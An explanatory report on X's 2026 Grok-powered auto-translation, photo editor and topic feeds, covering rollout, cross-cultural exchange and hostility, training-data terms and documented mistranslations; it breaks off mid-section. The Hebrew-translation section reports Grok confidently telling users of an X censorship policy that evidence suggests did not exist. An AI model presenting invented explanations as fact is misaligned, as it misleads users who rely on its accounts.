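# X's Grok-powered translation, photo editor and personalized feeds

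## What X released in April 2026

In April 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, added Grok, an AI model from its parent company, to three functions of its app. X began automatically translating posts for readers worldwide. It added a photo editor that follows instructions typed in ordinary words. It also let paying subscribers with iPhones pin single-topic feeds that Grok helps fill. With these feeds, X released a control that keeps a chosen topic out of a user's main feed for a day.

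That main feed is For You, which X shows by default. It mixes posts from accounts the user follows with recommended posts from strangers. A second feed, Following, leaves out the recommended posts. Both feeds rely on software. SocialBee's *(November 2) 2026 X (Twitter) updates and news* (2026), a running list of changes from a company that sells social media scheduling tools, reports that X has used AI to sort the Following feed since December 2025.

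### X, Grok and their owners

Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X the next year. Grok comes from xAI, an AI company Musk founded in 2023. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, so X was part of SpaceX through xAI by the time of the April releases. That month, Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* (2026) described xAI as the parent company of X, and Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) treated xAI as a division of SpaceX. By October the division had changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, according to Smith (2026) in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*.

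As a result, X now gets its AI from within its own group of companies. It had relied mainly on Google for translation until mid-2025.

Grok is the name of both a chatbot available inside X and the family of models behind it. At the core of the family is a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating this prediction. If the input is a Japanese post with an instruction to translate it into English, a good continuation is the translation, and if the instruction asks for the post's topic, a good continuation is a label such as "sports". Editing a picture requires a model that can also produce images, guided by the typed instruction, so a single model may not do all three jobs despite the shared name. In the announcements quoted by the press, X credits "Grok" without a version number.

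Two of the April features went only to subscribers of Premium, X's paid plan, which the company does not sell in every country. X's help pages describe the plan as it stood before October 2026, with three tiers: Basic from $3 a month on the web, Premium from $8 and Premium+ from $40. The middle tier comes with a blue checkmark and about half the usual ads in the two main feeds, and the top tier removes most ads. Plans cost more in the phone apps because of app store fees, and the App Store lists the middle tier at $11 a month.

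The plan names changed when the company began selling a single subscription to X, Grok and the code editor Cursor on October 12, 2026. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists the $8 plan with the checkmark and fewer ads as Plus, and Premium as a $30 plan. Existing subscribers can keep their old plan. A "Premium subscriber" in the April announcements could therefore have joined for $8 a month, or possibly less, because X did not specify which tiers it meant by Premium. SocialBee, however, lists Custom Timelines under Premium and Premium+ but not Basic.

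### The releases and their dates

Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced all four functions in posts on X. In the table, iOS is the iPhone's operating system and "web" means X in a browser.

| Announced | Function | Platform at launch | Who gets it | Later platforms and earlier starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Auto-translate, worldwide | No platform named | All users | United States and Japan from late March |
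| April 7 | Photo Editor | iOS | No subscription requirement reported | Android: test version only in July; no date for general release or for web |
| April 22 | Custom Timelines | iOS | Premium | Android: July 20; no date for web or free accounts |
| April 22 | Snooze Topics | iOS and web | Premium | Android: July 20; no date for free accounts |

Auto-translate shows a post in the reader's own language without a tap. X began rolling it out worldwide on April 7, though some accounts had to wait. Cubbins, a reporter at the technology site PiunikaWeb, told readers who did not have it yet to expect it within days. People in the United States and Japan had been using it since late March, although Cubbins mentions only the American launch. X added an off switch after some early users asked for one. Social Media Today also reported a release to "all users worldwide". Neither outlet ties the function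 to a subscription, so free accounts were included from the start. It is less clear whether the website and the two phone apps all received it on the same day, since neither report breaks the release down by platform.

The Photo Editor is part of the screen where users write posts. Users can draw on a picture, add text, blur parts of it, or type instructions for Grok to edit it. X released the editor for iPhones on April 7 and promised an Android version "soon". Neither Engadget nor Social Media Today mentions a subscription requirement, but free accounts may not have access to every tool. X had earlier limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, after users reportedly made millions of sexualized images with it, and neither report specifies whether that limit covers typed edits in the new editor.

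Custom Timelines came two weeks later. Subscribers got a button next to the Following tab for pinning a feed on any of more than 75 topics. MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* lists design, robotics and real estate as examples. Snooze Topics, released the same day, keeps a topic out of For You for 24 hours.

Reports disagree about whether Custom Timelines launched on the web as well as iOS, but iOS alone is better supported. Ansari, in *X rolls out Custom Timelines and Snooze Topics for Premium users*, lists both features on iOS and web. MacRumors and BeInCrypto's *X Debuts Grok-Powered Custom Timelines for Niche Topic Feeds* list Custom Timelines on iOS only, and IBTimes UK's *X 'Custom Timelines' Explained* (2026) adds that X was still testing the Android and web versions. The disagreement probably comes from a second post by Bier that day, which IBTimes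 UK reproduces. That post is about Snooze Topics and ends with "Rolling out now on iOS and Web for Premium subscribers". A user guide from the following day, *What is X’s [Snooze Topics]?* (2026), confirms that Snooze Topics was available on iOS and web but not in the Android app.

### Android, the web and free accounts

Android users waited about three months for the two feed controls. Bier explained why in early July, when someone asked why a new video editor had also come out on iPhones first. X was rewriting its Android app, Bier said, which made it hard to keep the app on par with the other versions. The exchange appears in *X launches new video editor on iOS* (2026), on roboin, the blog of a web developer who follows changes to X closely.

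The rewrite took more than a year. X announced the finished app on July 20, 2026, and MediaPost's *X Announces Completion Of Year-Long Android App Rebuild* (2026) reports that Bier called it one of the largest engineering projects since Musk's takeover. The roboin developer's *X launches rebuilt Android app and details the changes* (2026) lists Custom Timelines and topic snoozing among the new app's features, and is the evidence for the July date in the table. The developer used a beta build on one phone, a Google Pixel 8, and had taken part in a long trial of the new app that X opened only to some Premium subscribers. The report is therefore good evidence that the functions had reached Android, but hardly any evidence of what a free account would find there.

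By contrast, in July the developer found the Photo Editor only in X Lite, the test version of the rebuilt app, and X had not released it broadly. Bier said the video editor and a tool for recording video reactions to posts would soon move from testing to the main Android app, but he did not include the Photo Editor.

No source gives a date for the Photo Editor's general release on Android after that. SocialBee's list, which runs to November 2, 2026, doesn't include it, but the list also leaves out the July launch of the rebuilt Android app and the worldwide start of auto-translate in April, so the release could easily be missing too. No source gives a date for the Photo Editor on the web version of X. Custom Timelines were in testing on the web in April, according to IBTimes UK, but no source dates their release there.

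It is also unclear whether X has opened Custom Timelines to free accounts. In April, IBTimes UK and Ansari both noted that X had announced nothing about doing so. According to SocialBee, X added the feature to its official list of Premium benefits in May, which suggests that the company meant to keep charging for it. In November 2026, X's App Store description listed Custom Timelines among the things anyone can do on X and left them out of the sentence on what Premium unlocks. This is weak evidence that X had dropped the paywall, because the description is advertising copy and the same list includes subscribing to Premium. There is no date for free access to Snooze Topics either.

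### Where the information comes from

Most of what outsiders know about these functions first appeared in short posts on X. Bier's announcement of Snooze Topics, as IBTimes UK reproduces it, is two sentences long. Other details came from lower-ranking staff. Social Media Today based its account of the earlier release of Grok's automatic translation to all US users on a Japanese-language post by Ray Hotate, an xAI engineer. Bier later credited Hotate and a colleague, Yuki Arano.

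Posts like these are fairly reliable about what X released, when and on which devices, because thousands of users would notice a mistake within hours. They are much less useful for judging quality. When X launched auto-translate worldwide, Bier wrote that the translations had "improved substantially over the last couple months". Readers cannot check this statement because it includes no error rate, no comparison with the Google system X had used before and no indication of which languages improved.

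AI developers often fill that gap by publishing a technical report with a new model, including test results and some account of the training. Engadget, MacRumors, Social Media Today and Cubbins mention no such report for any of the April features in their launch coverage.

Journalists and bloggers fill some of the gaps by testing the features. The roboin developer, for example, used the old and new Android apps side by side for more than a year and recorded the version numbers, which makes the findings easy to repeat. Most launch-day articles just restate Bier's posts, sometimes with the demonstration pictures Bier attached. Restating them can introduce errors, as the mix-up over Custom Timelines on the web shows. Several articles that agree may therefore all depend on one source.

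Outsiders have firmer evidence about the feeds because X has published part of the code that selects and ranks posts. The code shows which signals the system takes in and the order in which the steps run, though it may not exactly match what X runs on its servers. Outsiders can check translation and photo editing mainly by submitting posts and pictures and examining the results.

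## How automatic translation works and spreads posts across languages

In the spring of 2026, X began automatically translating foreign posts and recommending them to people who did not follow their authors. X's worldwide announcement in April focused on the translation, but the recommendations probably did as much to bring strangers from different countries into the same conversations.

### From a button to a default

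For years, X translated posts in other languages only when a reader clicked "Translate post." In June 2025 it began replacing Google's translations with Grok's, and in August it extended Grok's to all users in the United States. By then, Grok could translate most languages at least to some degree, according to Social Media Today.

According to a summary reproduced by Social Media Today, users complained that the switch to the early version was forced, the translations were less accurate, and the translated text replaced the original instead of appearing below it. Grok wrote that summary, so it is poor evidence of how many users were unhappy. But users also posted examples in which Grok had guessed at a likely meaning and lost the subtext.

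It is not entirely clear how automatic the August version was. Hotate, the xAI engineer, wrote in the announcement that Grok would automatically translate posts from languages around the world into English. Social Media Today took this to mean that Grok would now handle the translation when a reader chose "Translate post". Later reports say X began showing translations automatically in late March 2026, so Social Media Today's reading is probably right for most users.

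X first displayed translations automatically for American users. On March 30, Hotate posted that X was extending this to Japanese-language users, and the worldwide release followed on April 7. *Maybe it's better if you don't understand?* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media, reproduces Hotate's post but dates the worldwide launch to March 30, although the post mentions only Japanese users.

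Even then, "worldwide" did not cover every language. In April, King of Computer Media reported that Chinese was still to come, and Chinese-language users got automatic translation in late May. The same article also listed Korean as missing, which is harder to believe because a week earlier Asia Business Daily's *Rebuilding the Tower of Babel* had described a stir on Korean social media over conversations with users from other countries.

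### What happens to a single post

On May 3 a Japanese user posted photographs of friends sharing grilled beef and beer outdoors. The text began with "BBQ in JAPAN" in English, followed by a short Japanese sentence. PJ Media (2026), a conservative American site, embedded the post in a column and quoted the Japanese sentence in English as "They are country boys."

To show that sentence in English, X must identify the post's language and the reader's preferred language. Translation is on by default once the reader has set a preferred language in the account settings. If the post is in a different language, Grok translates it and X displays the translation in place of the original.

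A small label, such as "Translated from Japanese", marks a translated post, and "Show original" restores the original text. A gear icon opens the translation settings, where readers can turn off automatic translation altogether or, as Cubbins notes, choose which languages X translates. Someone who reads both English and Spanish can leave Spanish posts as they are and still get Japanese ones in English.

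Reports disagree about whether the original text stays on the screen. *X Replaces Google Translate with Grok*, from the Ukrainian news site razomua.media, says the translation appears directly below the original. *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation*, from Unseen Japan, an English-language site about Japan, describes readers who see only English or Japanese text and may not realize that software has translated it. Unseen Japan's account is better supported because it fits the complaints of 2025 and the experience of the PJ Media columnist, who sometimes embeds a post in an article without noticing that it is in another language. The article's readers then can't read the post, because X does not translate embedded posts.

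If someone who works with posts for a living overlooks the label, casual readers probably overlook it often. Unseen Japan argues that this is the biggest difference from the old system, where the button reminded people that they were reading a machine translation and should be a little wary of it. Without that reminder, readers tend to take every word as the author's own, including words Grok guessed at. The novelist Yuu Kamiya, who speaks Japanese and Portuguese, complained in a July 1 post that X was displaying things the authors had never written, and about 84,000 people liked it.

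X also translates replies automatically. An American can answer a Japanese post in English, and the author can read the answer in Japanese and write back in Japanese, without either of them pressing a button. For a few days in March, this probably worked mostly in one direction, because Americans had automatic translation and most Japanese users did not. A Japanese author who received hundreds of English replies on March 28 would have had to translate them with the button.

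Authors have less control over translation than readers. The gear icon changes only what the person using it sees, and the launch coverage describes no setting that lets authors stop X from translating their posts. An author can make the account private, but only approved followers can then see the posts.

### What X has not disclosed

Musk announced the change on March 29. LatestLY (2026), an Indian news site, reported it the next morning and said there were no further technical specifications. The worldwide release nine days later came with little more technical detail.

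X hasn't said which version of Grok translates posts, which matters because Social Media Today credits the progress since 2025 to later Grok models. If X replaces the model again, translations could improve in one language and get worse in another without any notice to readers. X also hasn't said whether Grok receives the rest of the conversation or the attached picture when it translates a post. A three-word reply can be hard to translate without the post it answers.

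The cost is also unknown, and it depends heavily on whether X stores and reuses its translations, which the company has not said. A post with 24 million views would need a few dozen translations at most if X stored one for each language, but it could need millions if X ran the model again for each reader. Storing translations is so much cheaper that X very likely does it, at least for popular posts.

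Without published quality tests, X could at least release figures on how often readers tap "Show original", a rough sign of where they distrust the translation.

### Why recommendation mattered

In the same announcement, Musk said Grok would also recommend posts from other languages. Without this part, automatic translation would probably have changed little.

Most people on X follow accounts whose language they can read. The Following feed shows only those accounts, so it would have had few foreign-language posts to translate. For You includes strangers' posts, but X chooses them by predicting how the user will react, and people rarely like or answer a post they can't read. A system that learns from such reactions is unlikely to show a Japanese post to someone who doesn't read Japanese. Translation can make that post readable, but X must also select it for the feed.

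The history of the button supports this. According to Unseen Japan, conversations mostly stayed within their own language communities for years, although anyone could have pressed "Translate post". Grok began translating posts for the button's American users in August 2025, and none of the reports on the 2026 exchange describes a comparable surge in the seven months that followed. If Hotate was right to call the August version automatic, the case for recommendation is stronger, because American readers would have had automatic translation for months before the exchange took off.

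Users writing about the change in April also described seeing foreign posts they had not asked for. One compared it to waking up and finding an Italian man and an Indonesian woman going through the fridge. That post reached 9.92 million views, according to Asia Business Daily. *Shades of hope and danger in X's automatic AI translation quirk* (2026), a column from Japan's Asahi Shimbun republished by QOSHE, describes an odd post about American cola that appeared in the columnist's feed. A Reddit user asked why racist posts by Japanese people were suddenly appearing in For You.

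This evidence cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two changes, because X introduced them within days of each other while Grok's translations were also improving. X could show which change had which effect by publishing the share of foreign-language posts in For You before and after March 2026, or a comparison of users who had only translation with users who had both, but it has released neither.

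Asia Business Daily found Reddit users sharing instructions for turning off automatic translation. Some complained about the quality of the translations, and others about seeing content they did not want to know about. The gear icon deals with bad translations but may do nothing about unwanted posts, since Bier and the launch coverage describe it only as a control over translation. A user who turns translation off might still receive the same posts in a language they can't read.

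### The Japanese–American exchange

Japan was a promising place to start because its users post a lot and few people outside the country could read their posts. King of Computer Media cites an estimate of about 75 million active X users there, roughly 60 percent of the population, and says they write almost as many posts a day as Americans do.

On March 26 a manga artist who posts as Futoshi SLIM shared a drawing of US service members in Sasebo, a port city with an American naval base. They are at a yakiniku restaurant, where diners grill their own meat at the table, and are very excited about the bacon. X translated the post, and former service members replied with their own memories. Unseen Japan reports that the media sociologist Masahiko Shoji uses the drawing as an example of the new system's benefits. Under the old system, discussion of the drawing would probably have stayed small and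 among Japanese users.

A day later another Japanese user, @hotcake_kun_, posted a wish to attend an American barbecue someday. *Japanese Social Media User's BBQ Wish Goes Viral*, from the Louisiana radio station KPEL News, reports hundreds of American replies, with invitations to barbecues all over the country.

Americans soon began to write for Japanese readers. They could post in English and rely on X to translate. In the cola post that reached the Asahi columnist, the writer said good morning to "my Japanese friends" and asked whether they knew of "Farmer's Coke", a Southern habit of putting salted peanuts in Coca-Cola. In early May, PJ Media highlighted an American who had marinated steaks in Japanese barbecue sauce.

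It is harder to say how many people saw these posts. Unseen Japan, in an article written no earlier than July, gives about 24 million views and 81,900 likes for the March 26 drawing. King of Computer Media, in an April 23 article, cites The Japan Times for nearly 50 million views of a Japanese user's story about neighbors on a US military base having a barbecue. The drawing shows a restaurant in Sasebo, so the two figures are probably for different posts, not counts of the same post at different times.

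Neither figure measures how many foreigners read a translation. X counts a view when it displays a post, and some of the drawing's 24 million views must have come from Japan. Unseen Japan writes that the post reached tens of millions of readers overseas, but 24 million views can't support that claim.

Bier called the launch "the largest cultural exchange event in history". The Tech Outlook's *Auto-Translate feature rolling out worldwide on X (formerly known as Twitter)* dates this claim to March, and Asia Business Daily quotes a nearly identical line from the worldwide release in April, so Bier seems to have used it twice. Unseen Japan thinks the claim is not entirely hyperbole, since millions of people could join conversations they had been unable to read. But a few days of very popular posts about meat are weak evidence for a claim about all of history. Bier offered no measure of exchange,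 and X has not said how many people answered a post in another language or kept talking to its author afterwards.

The American government welcomed the exchange between American and Japanese users. Sarah Rogers, an undersecretary of state, told reporters on April 7 that the two groups had "taken great delight in knowing each other better". In Jiji Press' *U.S. Welcomes Growing Exchanges with Japan via X* (2026), Rogers also says it was no coincidence that the surge of friendly posts was between America and Japan, and credits the two countries' stable relationship. A simpler explanation for why the surge began there is that X had switched on automatic translation in those two countries first, though good relations may well have affected the tone.

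By the end of April, the friendship over brisket already felt long past to Patrick St. Michel, who writes a newsletter from Japan. In *The World Wants A "Convenient Japan"*, St. Michel (2026) was fascinated by the episode but also queasy about it.

### Hostile posts and the objections to them

The same system carried xenophobic posts to foreign readers. King of Computer Media wrote in April that tens of thousands of xenophobic and racist remarks had spread overnight beyond the Japanese-speaking part of X. The article doesn't explain how they were counted, and it makes sweeping statements about the Japanese as a people, so there is little reason to trust the number.

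The reactions it collected on Reddit are easier to check. In mid-April a user who described herself as a 17-year-old African-American girl wrote that she had been fascinated by Japan for years but had lost respect for the Japanese after reading translated posts, many of them hostile to Black people and immigrants. Within days her post had 1,945 likes and more than 1,035 comments. Others disagreed with her. One replied that anyone who judged all Americans by the craziest things Americans write every day would hate them too, and that reply got 267 likes.

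A Reddit user blamed X's ranking system in a popular answer, arguing that it favors posts with many comments and quotations, which angry posts tend to attract. The user had no inside knowledge of the system, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to hostile posts in any language. Translation increases the number of people who might take offense and reply.

Some Japanese users also objected. Kanon Aoki, a YouTuber and former television presenter, found it depressing to watch foreigners' impressions of Japan worsen. In Al Bawaba's *X accused of ruining Japan's reputation by former TV presenter*, Aoki blames a "tiny fraction" of users who mock things overseas and drag down the whole country's image. The complaint is partly about sampling, because a foreigner who knows Japan mainly through For You sees the posts that drew the strongest reactions and has few others to compare them with.

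Governments also used translated posts. In July, *X's auto-translation feature exposes Japan's wartime denialism to the world* (People's Daily Online, 2026) argued that X had made Japanese denial of Second World War atrocities visible abroad. The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and the war remains a source of dispute between the Chinese and Japanese governments. The article is therefore better evidence of how a state can use translated posts than of how common such denial is in Japan.

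By autumn the quarrels had spread to other languages, and one of the largest was between French and Japanese users in October. *Why French and Japanese X Users Declared War On Each Other* (Allen, 2026) traces it to protests in France over living costs and education funding, which some Japanese users took as a warning about immigration. On October 19 an account with nearly 200,000 followers shared a fabricated picture of masked men robbing an elderly French couple and wrote that Japan would soon look like this. The post received more than 29,000 likes.

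French-speaking users hit back, and the insults soon turned to World War II. One user wrote that without manga and food the Japanese were "just Nazis", and got more than 106,000 likes. Japanese users brought up France's defeat in 1940, in two replies that got about 66,000 and 41,000 likes. A French-speaking user's October 24 joke about the atomic bombing of Hiroshima got more than 324,000 likes.

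Allen treats automatic translation as only part of the explanation, which seems right. The fabricated picture needed no translation to reach Japan, and the account that spread it there wrote in Japanese for Japanese followers. Translation mattered more once the two sides began answering each other, but the like counts don't show who was reading. A French joke could get most of its likes from French speakers who saw the original. The joke about Hiroshima got about four times as many likes as Unseen Japan recorded for the drawing from Sasebo. But journalists pick out the most popular posts of a quarrel, so this comparison cannot show whether translation spreads more hostility than friendliness overall.

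Similar complaints came from Nigeria. Adeyinka (2026), in *Did Elon Musk Unite or Divide The World With Translated Twitter Posts*, argues that the feature has emboldened bigots, who now know that the people they insult will understand them. Aoki, by contrast, worries about Japanese posts reaching readers their writers never had in mind. Adeyinka also believes that translation has cleared up some old stereotypes while creating new ones, but gives no figures for either effect.

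### Creators and foreign readers

X pays some users a share of its revenue, based partly on how often people see their posts. In March 2026, the month automatic translation started, Bier announced that views from a creator's home region would count for more. The change was meant to reward posts that resonate with people in the creator's country, people in neighboring countries and speakers of the same language. As Social Media Today explains, users outside the US had been posting about American politics because it brought more engagement and so more money. Many prominent accounts criticized the plan, and Musk canceled it before it took effect.

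Bier's plan would have worked against automatic translation because it paid less for views from outside a poster's home region. A Japanese artist whose drawing becomes popular in America gains millions of views there, but they would have been worth less than Japanese ones. Someone abroad who writes about American politics for the money would also have earned less from American views. With the rule gone, both can keep earning from American readers at the old rate, and translation means the political poster doesn't have to write in English.

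This gives creators a reason to seek attention from foreign readers, including by posting recipes or insults. There is no evidence that money drove any of the viral posts described above, and X has not published how much creators earn from readers in other languages.

### Posts as training data for Grok

razomua.media warns that every translation potentially goes toward training xAI's models. X does claim broad rights over posts, but this particular claim rests on a misreading.

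Users grant those rights in X's terms of service. Under the version dated October 9, 2026, anyone who posts on X gives the company a worldwide, royalty-free license to use the content for any purpose, such as translating it. The license also lets X train its AI models, "whether generative or another type", on the content, and rules out payment. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' legal documents, quotes the clause in full in *Content License Including AI Training*. The training clause was already in the terms before October 9, as ConductAtlas' *License Includes AI and Machine Learning Training* shows the same wording in a copy saved on October 1. According to X's Privacy Center, anyone who kept using the service on or after October 9 accepted the updated terms.

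X therefore doesn't need an author's further consent to translate a post or train on it. Its stated practice is narrower. According to its help page on Grok, X may share with xAI, for training, public posts, the likes and reposts they attract, public profiles and users' conversations with Grok. Posts from private accounts are excluded.

The help page's mention of "translations" probably caused razomua.media's error. The word appears in a passage about people who speak to Grok. Grok may transcribe or translate what they say, and X may share the result with xAI to personalize the chatbot. The passage does not cover translated posts in a feed. X may still use those translations for training, because its license is broad enough to allow it, but the help page does not list them.

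razomua.media also suggests the gear icon as a way out. The icon only changes what a reader sees. The setting that matters for training is under "Privacy & Safety", then "Data sharing and personalization", then "Grok & Third-party Collaborators". A user can withdraw both public posts and conversations with Grok there. X has offered this choice since July 16, 2024, according to the FDPIC, Switzerland's data protection regulator, which concluded that it was enough to comply with Swiss law.

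Even after a user opts out, X may use a conversation with Grok for training if the user rates one of the answers with a thumbs up or down. X also warns that Grok will learn from people's interactions with any feature it powers, such as recommendations, regardless of this setting. Grok powers automatic translation too, so the same exception could apply when a reader taps "Show original" or replies to a translated post, though X has not said whether it does.

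### Threads tries the same idea

In December 2026, Threads, Meta's text-based social network, also began testing automatic translation. People in the United States will see Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts translated into English. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Threads tests automatic post translations* that the app already had a manual option at the end of each post, as X did before March. Threads had said in June that it was working on translation for live chats.

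The Threads test resembles the first days of X's release, when American readers could follow Japanese conversations more easily than Japanese readers could follow American ones. A Japanese user whose post becomes popular in the United States will still have to tap to translate the replies. Threads says it wants to make it easier to see what people around the world are talking about, but it has not announced that it will also recommend more foreign posts. If it doesn't, the test may have much less effect than X's release did.

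Some Threads users have already objected that the translations will contain mistakes and that conversations will become confusing if the app no longer displays the original text. These concerns would be familiar to X's users.

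## How accurate the translations are

No one has published a measurement of how accurate X's automatic translations are. The available evidence is limited to studies of other AI models translating similar text and individual mistakes that users noticed. If Grok does about as well as the leading models in those studies, most posts in widely spoken languages keep their basic meaning. The remaining errors are hard to spot because a wrong translation usually reads as smoothly as a correct one.

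### Why a wrong translation can read well

A language model predicts each word of a translation from the original post and the words it has already written. If the post is clear and its language is common in the training data, the original text determines most of the word choices. If a word is rare or the post leaves something out, the original narrows the options much less, and the model tends to choose words that usually appear in similar sentences. The English stays grammatical in both cases because the model learned it from a vast number of other texts.

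*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that most translation systems get wrong. In one, a Greek speaker describes a power cut, a missed deadline and furious clients, then adds an idiom that literally tells someone called Charalambos to go and cry, but means that the whole thing was a disaster. Google Translate turned the idiom into "Claf' the Charalambe", which makes no sense in English. Gemma 4, a Google language model, wrote "Cry me a river", which is fluent English but changes the meaning by mocking the people in trouble.

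The same study suggests that models often fail because they don't notice a trap they could have avoided. Whoever submitted an example also wrote rules for what a correct translation must get right. A group of language models passed 7.2 percent of the examples on average without seeing the rules and 89.8 percent with them. Some rules practically give the answer away (one explains that "babka" means a pastry), so the second figure overstates what the models could have done alone. When the models wrote their own rules before translating, they passed only 12.9 percent.

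Readers have trouble spotting translation mistakes because those who need a translation usually can't check it against the original, and X marks translated posts with only a small label.

Even bilingual readers may overlook errors. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 people to rate translations of 317 examples in languages they spoke fluently. At first the raters gave human translations 81 points out of 100 and translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the study, 77. After they read the rules, the human score rose to 91 and Gemini's fell to 68. The raters may have missed mistakes until someone pointed them out, or they may have cared less about those mistakes than the people who wrote the rules.

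*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes making translation more visible to users. They would opt in, could see the original beside the translation, and could suggest better wording. Badges would show how confident the model was. The side-by-side text would help anyone who knows a little of the other language. The badges are less promising, because a model that fails to detect an ambiguous word may well report high confidence in its translation.

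### A Japanese post without a subject

Japanese writers often leave out the subject and object of a sentence when the context makes them clear. Unseen Japan gives the example of a post that says only "Finally did it." One way to write this in Japanese is ついにやった (*tsui ni yatta*). *Tsui ni* means "finally", and *yatta* means "did". The verb has the same form whether the writer, the reader or someone else did it.

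At least two English translations are possible:

- "I finally did it!" The writer has finished something and is pleased.
- "He's finally gone and done it." The writer is commenting on another person, perhaps with disapproval.

A translator has to work out who acted, what they did and how the writer feels about it. A photo of a finished model ship would point to the first reading. If the post were a reply to news that a politician had insulted a foreign leader, the second reading would be much more likely. Grok may have to choose without either clue. If it chose the first reading for the reply about the politician, the writer would seem to be boasting about the insult.

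A cautious translator could leave the subject out in English too and write "Finally did it", although most readers would still assume the writer meant "I". This doesn't work in longer sentences, where English grammar requires a subject.

Names cause a related problem because many Japanese characters have several pronunciations, and the writing doesn't indicate which one a person uses. Unseen Japan reports that users have noticed X sometimes showing the surname Takaichi as "Takai". The site points out that people studying Japanese struggle with names too. X doesn't mark which names are guesses, however, so they look the same as the names it got right.

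### Documented mistranslations

The most serious known error changed a diplomatic message. In January 2026, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi replied in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, to Maldivian president Mohamed Muizzu's greetings on India's Republic Day. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* gives the real message and Grok's version in English. Modi had sent warm greetings on the 77th Republic Day, promised to keep working for the people of both countries, and wished Maldivians "a future filled with prosperity and happiness".

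Grok's translation began "Sukuriyya, Raayithun Majlis." It then said that the Maldives had held celebrations of India's "77th Independence Day", and it accused the Maldivian government of involvement in "anti-India campaigns" and of leading protests. Modi's message contained nothing like these accusations. Deccan Chronicle's *Grok AI Mistranslation of PM Modi’s Maldives Post Sparks Online Row* reports that screenshots spread widely and that people worried readers would mistake the text for India's official position.

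The translation kept a few details, such as the number 77 and the names of the two countries. "Sukuriyya" is probably the Dhivehi word for thanks, but Grok left it untranslated and later wrote of "this Sukuriya government", as if it were a name. Dhivehi has only a few hundred thousand speakers, so Grok probably had little Dhivehi text to learn from. It probably had far more English text about India and the Maldives, much of it about their political quarrels, and the invented campaigns may have come from that text.

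This happened before X translated posts automatically for most users, so many readers must have asked for the translation and known they were reading one.

Another error occurred in a translation from English into Japanese. The American account of the mobile game Fate/Grand Order announced an event called "Murder at the Kumano Hot Springs", a collaboration with the visual novel *Witch on the Holy Night*. X's Japanese translation instead named *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*, an unrelated franchise about girls with magical powers. According to Automaton's *Japanese Fate/Grand Order players almost tricked*, Japanese fans were surprised because the American game seemed to be getting an event that theirs was not.

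The correct Japanese title is *Mahōtsukai no Yoru*, and the title Grok supplied begins with *Mahō Shōjo*. Both start with the word for magic, and *Madoka Magica* is much better known, so it was a likely continuation for a model that did not recognize the English title. Automaton once prints that title as "Witch on the Holy Knight". If the post contained the same misspelling, the title would have been harder to recognize. But the post also included an animated image that clearly identified the work, so Grok either did not receive the image or failed to use it.

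Grok can also mistranslate very short posts. Masahiro Sakurai, creator of the Super Smash Bros. video games, shared a Nintendo announcement with the single word ほうほう (*hōhō*), an interjection similar to "oh, I see". Fans who didn't speak Japanese asked Grok what it meant. Otaku USA's *Fans Are Confused After AI Mistranslates Masahiro Sakurai Tweet* reports that Grok repeatedly mistranslated it.

The novelist Yuu Kamiya made a broader complaint in July. Kamiya's main objection was that X "arbitrarily paraphrases" posts, rather than that its wording is clumsy, and Kamiya predicted misunderstandings. As a bilingual writer, Kamiya can compare originals with translations, which most readers can't. But Unseen Japan's account doesn't include a post by Kamiya with its mistranslation, so it is weaker evidence than the Modi case. The complaint was popular, but many of the people who liked it may never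 have checked a translation.

These cases don't show how often Grok makes mistakes. They became news because they involved a prime minister, a famous game or a well-known author, and someone who knew both languages noticed the error. A similar error in a post with 40 views would probably go unnoticed, and so would the many posts that Grok translates correctly.

### The dispute over Hebrew posts

In November 2025, some users could not translate certain Hebrew posts for several days, according to al-bab's *How X got into a muddle over ‘inflammatory’ posts in Hebrew*. The translation button worked normally on other Hebrew posts, but on these it returned a message that Hebrew was not currently supported.

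When a user asked why, Grok answered that X had disabled translation from Hebrew because it "often amplified inflammatory or policy-violating content". In other replies, Grok described a narrower policy, under which X translated neutral posts but not inflammatory ones, and said that machine translation tended to make Hebrew sound more violent than it was.

al-bab asked for an example and got one within a minute, a sports fan's "We slaughtered them in the game". The site took this as a clue that X was searching posts for violent words, though it doubted that English readers would misunderstand such a common figure of speech. But Grok had produced the sentence on request. It shows that the chatbot could illustrate the supposed policy and says very little about whether X had one.

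The Forward's *Grok said Hebrew translation was disabled on X — but it’s not* traced the rumor to a post advertising a pop group's new single, "I, Butterfly". An account called Red Pill Media shared a screenshot of the error message and claimed that X was hiding Jewish calls for genocide. The original post only listed the song's composers and the band's members. It had an English title in the middle of Hebrew text, and The Forward suggests that the mix of alphabets confused the software. The error message was a pop-up from the iPhone's built-in Apple translation tool, not from X.

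The evidence favors a technical fault over a policy. X never confirmed a policy. The only source for one was Grok, and there is no sign that it had access to information about internal decisions. Users had already posted theories about hate speech under the screenshot, and The Forward thinks Grok repeated them. A policy is also a poor explanation for the affected posts. One was a list of musicians, which is not inflammatory, and al-bab reports that users found other innocent posts that would not translate. A crude filter could have blocked some harmless posts by mistake, but it would not explain an error message from Apple's software.

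It is less certain that mixed alphabets were the cause. The Forward offers this only as a possibility. Grok confirmed it in another reply, but that reply is no better evidence than its description of the policy. Translation later returned to normal, but that could mean either that someone fixed a fault or that X dropped a policy. A better test would be to check whether the posts that failed contained Latin letters more often than those that worked.

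### How much user satisfaction reveals

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping app also known as RedNote, added translation by a language model on January 18, 2025, after millions of Americans joined for fear of a TikTok ban. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026) studied the reaction in 6,723 comments. These were the most prominent comments and their replies under 11 official posts about the function, excluding empty and irrelevant ones.

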